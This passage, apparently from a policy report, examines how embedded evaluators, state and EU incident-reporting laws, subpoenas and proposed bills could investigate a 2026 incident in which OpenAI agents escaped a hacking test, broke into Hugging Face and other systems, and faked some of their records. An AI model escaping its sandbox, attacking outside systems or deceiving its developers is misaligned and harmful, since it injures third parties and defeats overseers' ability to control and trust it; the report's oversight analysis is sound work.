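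Six people are also very few for a company like Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. A rough calculation supports him. If six people each worked 1,800 hours a year and spent half of that time reading transcripts, at ten minutes each, they would get through

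6 × 900 × 6 = 32,400

transcripts a year. When Anthropic searched its records for intrusions, its first scan alone flagged 9.2 million. The team could read about 0.35% of them.

The evaluators will therefore rely on AI to read for them, as METR did at OpenAI, and will have to watch for the same kinds of error. A small team can answer a well-chosen question, as METR's did about the agents' motive, but it can't promise that it has looked everywhere, and a company shouldn't use the team's presence to suggest that it has.

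### Bank examiners and the next incident

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they hurt the public. Krell thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Rotation is worth copying, since people who work inside a company for years may come to see its problems the way its managers do.

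The bigger difference is that examiners of US national banks have the legal power to go through all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank does not choose them, approve their questions or decide when they leave. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic offered it a place, and it can't make Anthropic hand over a document. But METR can publish its reports, while bank examiners' reports are generally confidential. This is valuable when nobody has the power to order a company to fix a problem, because publicity may be the only pressure available.

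None of the six arrangements has a published term requiring the company to give its evaluators access to a new incident. Anthropic comes closest, because METR may publish its own assessments of incidents there, and staff who discover an incident may tell METR the same day, unless it falls in an excluded category. But Anthropic's announced terms don't require staff to tell METR and set no deadline for informing it of an incident. METR's investigation of the four intrusions began under a separate agreement in September.

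Suppose that in early January 2027, while Transluce is at OpenAI, an unreleased OpenAI model breaks out of a hacking test and gets into a hospital's network. Transluce's task is to review alignment tests, so the incident would fall outside its original scope. It could ask for the transcripts, and OpenAI could refuse. Transluce could then appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, which might overrule the executives. If Transluce did get the transcripts, its agreement would bar it from publishing results about the model while the model remained internal. If OpenAI still withheld them, Transluce could at least tell the public in its report that it had asked.

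## What public authorities can demand after an AI incident

When OpenAI refuses a request from its embedded assessors, the most they can do is tell the public, whereas a public authority may be able to take the company to court. The new AI laws mostly require developers to report certain incidents and do much less to let anyone investigate them.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

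METR (2026) compares four laws that require frontier developers to report incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. The laws target the biggest companies. SB 53, for example, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table applies the four laws to the Hugging Face attack.

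| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a report due? | No, according to a state official | Doubtful, since they define an incident as California does; New York's law takes effect only on January 1, 2027 | Arguable on the Act's wording; probably yes on the European Commission's reading |
| To whom? | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
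| By when? | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours in New York | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under a voluntary code |
| With what content? | The date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description | Little more than the date and a brief summary | "Relevant information"; under the code, also the chain of events and the root cause |
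| Could the authority demand records or question staff? | Not under SB 53, but the attorney general has general powers to do both | Mainly through the attorneys general's general powers | Records and written answers, yes; no express power to compel interviews |
| Could it send investigators? | No right of entry like the NTSB's | No right of entry like the NTSB's | It can test the model, but has no express right to enter offices |

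The three state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the categories apply only after serious harm, such as an injury caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

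Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet one or more of these conditions but doubted it met them all. They were writing in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR reported in August that agents had faked some of their records, which made the case for deception much stronger. The risk of catastrophe is still hard to show, because copying one company's data is far less harmful than killing 50 people.

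On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and OpenAI published their reports 16 days later. Unless OpenAI had told the state more in private, Snow lacked the best evidence of deception when he concluded that no report was required. The definition has a basic flaw, because officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to file one only if it did.

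The definition also covers only models above the computing threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model that did most of the damage was above it. If it wasn't, SB 53 would not require a report about it, however badly it behaved. Developers are getting better results from the same amount of computing, so a growing number of dangerous models will probably fall below the threshold.

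### Why the European duty may be narrower than it looks

OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack. One might conclude that the European law works better than the American ones, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains why the duty may not be so broad. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.)

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". Lawmakers first wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning products built for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face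 attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and agents that copy data and passwords don't damage any.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. Its code of practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. The guidelines give the example of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to keep regulators informed about large risks that only the developer can see. But neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and a court could prefer the narrower wording.

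The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model. LawAI thinks the more natural trigger is the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way. An incident counts even if a model contributed only indirectly, so once Sol had brought the attack within the Act, OpenAI would have had to describe the internal model's part too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for staying silent. MLex (2026) describes a related debate over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

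OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so under the code's five-day limit it would have had until about July 25 to make a first report. It is hard to credit the law for the disclosure, because Hugging Face had already published news of the break-in. OpenAI did not report an earlier case that had attracted less attention. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, the public library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian government portal in June. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

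### What the AI Office can do next

The AI Office's powers are much stronger than its reporting rule. In August 2026, the Commission gained new authority to supervise model developers, according to Captain Compliance (2026), a compliance vendor.

Under article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply its safety documentation and any other information needed to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. If that is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by deeper technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

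A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose a company with a turnover of $40 billion hides an incident that it had to report under both laws, and thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught. Its greatest expected fine would be

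0.2 × 3% × $40 billion = $240 million

under the EU law, and 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000 in California for a single violation. The Californian figure is less than a good lawyer would charge to fight the case.

The right to run a model is particularly useful, and METR did not have it for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office could try to get access to that model, though OpenAI might argue that the Act does not cover internal models.

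Testing a model would not explain why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the June 27 alarm. The AI Office could ask for their messages if it needed them to judge whether OpenAI had obeyed the Act. But the Act's articles on models do not expressly allow it to question an employee under oath or search an office, so it would depend heavily on knowing which documents to ask for.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the office a formal alert, and the Commission decides whether to act on it. The panel cannot demand information from a developer itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so.

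### What California would have learned

If SB 53 had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could probably have complied with three sentences stating the date, that models in an internal test had deceived the company and broken into another company's systems, and why this counted as a critical safety incident. Its public statement of July 21 contained more than that.

Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know next: how hard it was to escape from the sandbox, whether the instructions pressured the agents to cheat, whether there had been similar incidents before, and how long OpenAI took to notice the break-in and tell the victim. LawAI finds nothing in SB 53 that lets the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. OpenAI later answered many of these questions in its technical report, but it chose what to include.

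When large developers assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, *SB 53* also requires them to send the state a summary of the assessment. These summaries could contain early warnings, but the developer decides which assessments to make. As LawAI points out, a company can therefore reduce what the state learns by examining its own risks less closely.

Little of this information would reach anyone outside government. The legal text on Counsel Stack exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They may not share them with other developers whose models could fail in the same way, and the public gets only an annual summary with the names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary of one or two incidents would either identify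 the company or be too vague to be useful.

California can force OpenAI to answer under older law, although its AI law did not entitle the state to even a short summary. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. He then issued a subpoena that also covers other incidents, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The state may now be able to obtain OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

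However, an attorney general is mainly trying to find out whether a company broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that the subpoena does not mean Bonta has found a violation. If he never finds one, he may have no case to bring and little reason to explain in public how the agents escaped. Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states that is also seeking information from OpenAI, and Florida's has asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it.

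### Congress, the FTC and the White House

| Federal route | Can it compel evidence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley's inquiry | Not by letter, though congressional committees can issue subpoenas | It depends on the committee's willingness to use a subpoena |
| Letters from individual members of the House or Senate | No | The company can ignore them or answer selectively |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | Yes, with enforcement by a court | It covers harm to consumers, not AI safety in general |
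| White House accord | No | Companies can leave or ignore it |

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI for documents and answers to his questions by October 1, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He objected that the outside investigators could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. He also accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue even though it knew agents were misbehaving. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* adds that he wanted the company's policies and procedures for handling such behaviour. His requests therefore covered much of what OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation.

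But his letter was only a request. The same week, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they would need to judge its models. The company answered both senators by pointing to the report it had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Knowingly lying to a committee's investigation is a crime, but ignoring a letter generally is not. Incomplete answers are harder to deal with than lies or silence. Lawmakers had no way to notice, for example, that OpenAI's August 31 reply to Congress left out the German wiki.

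At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has gone further. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency was examining the whole industry. Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Curi's source said the FTC also planned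 to make top executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an agency spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas.

This is probably the strongest federal power that anyone is using in these cases. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. But the FTC's authority is a poor fit for the subject, because it covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a private test, not in a product. The agency would have a better case if a company had told customers that its models were safe despite contrary evidence in its own files. The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations, which Curi does not name. If these include outside evaluators, the FTC could see findings that companies removed from public reports.

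The White House accord relies on promises. On December 3 the six companies that had signed it agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee at each company review the company's compliance.

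These deadlines are useful, especially for companies with no outside auditor. But the White House's milestones do not specify what an auditor must be allowed to see or whether it can publish. Anthropic could perhaps meet the requirement with Accenture, despite their joint business. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Supporters describe it as morally binding, and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the September hearing that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound".

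The accord might still have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that it has hired an independent auditor, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force that oversees the accord, so he knows what the companies promised. But he might be reluctant to accuse a partner in a project that the president has praised.

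According to Curi, the task force also announced in October that companies across the industry must immediately report incidents and fix them. It is not obvious what law would let the task force punish a company that failed to report one.

### Bills that would add audits or powers to investigate

| Proposal | What it would add | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Markey's board for AI-driven hacks | Investigations with subpoena power | Proposed in Congress |
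| FRONTIER Act | Federal transparency rules, and limits on state laws | Proposed in Congress |
| Senator Hawley's liability bill | Lawsuits and prosecutions over reckless design or use of agents | Announced; introduction date unclear on October 1 |
| Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill | A pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules | Announced in September |
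| Changes to California's SB 53 | Wider reporting, and perhaps investigations | The governor has ordered recommendations |

Only Markey's bill would clearly create something like the NTSB for AI. Hawley's would give prosecutors and victims a reason to investigate. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Victims who sued could get documents through discovery, but they would have to know that an agent had harmed them and whose agent it was.

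The FRONTIER Act could leave outsiders with less than they have now. It would override state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including the three in the first table. In one version, the override would remain even if a court struck down the new federal duties. States would then be unable to enforce their own laws, and US developers might not have to report incidents to anyone.

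A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, and the final law left it out. OpenAI, which once fought SB 53, now wants the state to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

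LawAI has described what a stronger version might contain. Developers would have to report any escape from their controls and any cyberattack by a model acting on its own, even if no harm resulted. They would also have to report near misses and keep the evidence of an incident for five years. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, order the developer to investigate particular questions, and publish its findings. This would fix most of the problems that the Hugging Face attack exposed. It is much easier for a developer to tell whether a model has escaped than whether it has "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe.

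### Whether authorities should be able to compel access

The main argument for compulsory access is that it lets the authority choose the questions. OpenAI gave METR a great deal of evidence, but only on seven questions, none of which covered OpenAI's own response to the warnings. An authority with legal powers could have started by questioning the on-call staff. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system is unfair to companies that reveal more, because they attract more scrutiny than those that reveal little.

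Voluntary cooperation can, however, be much faster than compulsion. METR had about 1,300 transcripts less than three weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, while British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been waiting for OpenAI's answers since February. Staff may also speak more freely to a researcher than to an official who could help to prosecute them. These are good reasons for an authority to ask first, but it can still keep a subpoena in reserve, as the NTSB does. A company has more reason to cooperate when it knows that the alternative is a court order.

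Companies worry that rivals will learn how they train their models. The worry is reasonable, but it applies mostly to publication, and an official can read a document without releasing it. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests. Under the codified text of SB 53, officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. Confidentiality does prevent the public from checking the evidence behind findings. But at least the decision about what stays secret would be made by an authority that doesn't sell AI models, rather than by the company, as under most of the voluntary arrangements.

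Government agencies get hacked too, and one that held the weights of several leading models would be an extremely attractive target. An agency rarely needs to hold them, because the AI Act lets officials test a model through the developer's interface. Investigators could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises.

**Self-incrimination.** Under US law, a company cannot refuse to produce documents because they might incriminate it, but an employee can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them personally. LawAI thinks there is a plausible argument for applying the main federal anti-hacking law to break-ins by AI agents, so the engineer who could best explain the June 27 decision might follow a lawyer's advice and say nothing. In the EU, a company must generally hand over existing documents but need not give answers that would admit wrongdoing.

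LawAI suggests borrowing an idea from aviation, a *safe harbour* that would shield a company from sanctions if it reports an incident. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it promptly. Crimes and accidents get no protection. An AI version would need similar limits, or a company could run a reckless test and escape punishment by reporting it. One solution would be to bar regulators from using the report itself as grounds for a fine but let them act on evidence they find elsewhere. LawAI also proposes a milder version for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than fining them.

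If investigators can demand every log and message, companies may keep fewer of them. This seems to me a harder problem than trade secrets.

 

A law can deal with part of it. LawAI's five-year rule would cover the records of an incident, and storing them is cheap. The 1,300 transcripts that METR received contain perhaps three billion words, and at about six bytes a word they come to

3 billion × 6 bytes = 18 gigabytes,

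which would fit on a phone. LawAI also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not protect itself by failing to look. Arnold and Llerena similarly want minimum standards for risk assessments, since otherwise a company that makes careless ones will have less to disclose. But no law can make an employee write down a doubt. Some staff would discuss an alarming test by telephone, or copy in a lawyer and hope that the message becomes privileged. Investigators would then need testimony to fill the gaps, which is another reason to offer some protection to employees who speak honestly.

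**Lack of expertise.** California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and few of its staff could interpret a thousand transcripts from AI agents. Both the AI Act and LawAI's proposal allow an authority to hire people who can. Arnold and Llerena think third-party auditors are well placed to do this kind of fact-finding. An authority would also have to pay for the kind of AI analysis that METR got free at OpenAI.

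Experts appointed by an authority would also have less reason to worry about whether the company will invite them back. But few groups can do this work, and several of the best already have agreements with the companies they would have to investigate.
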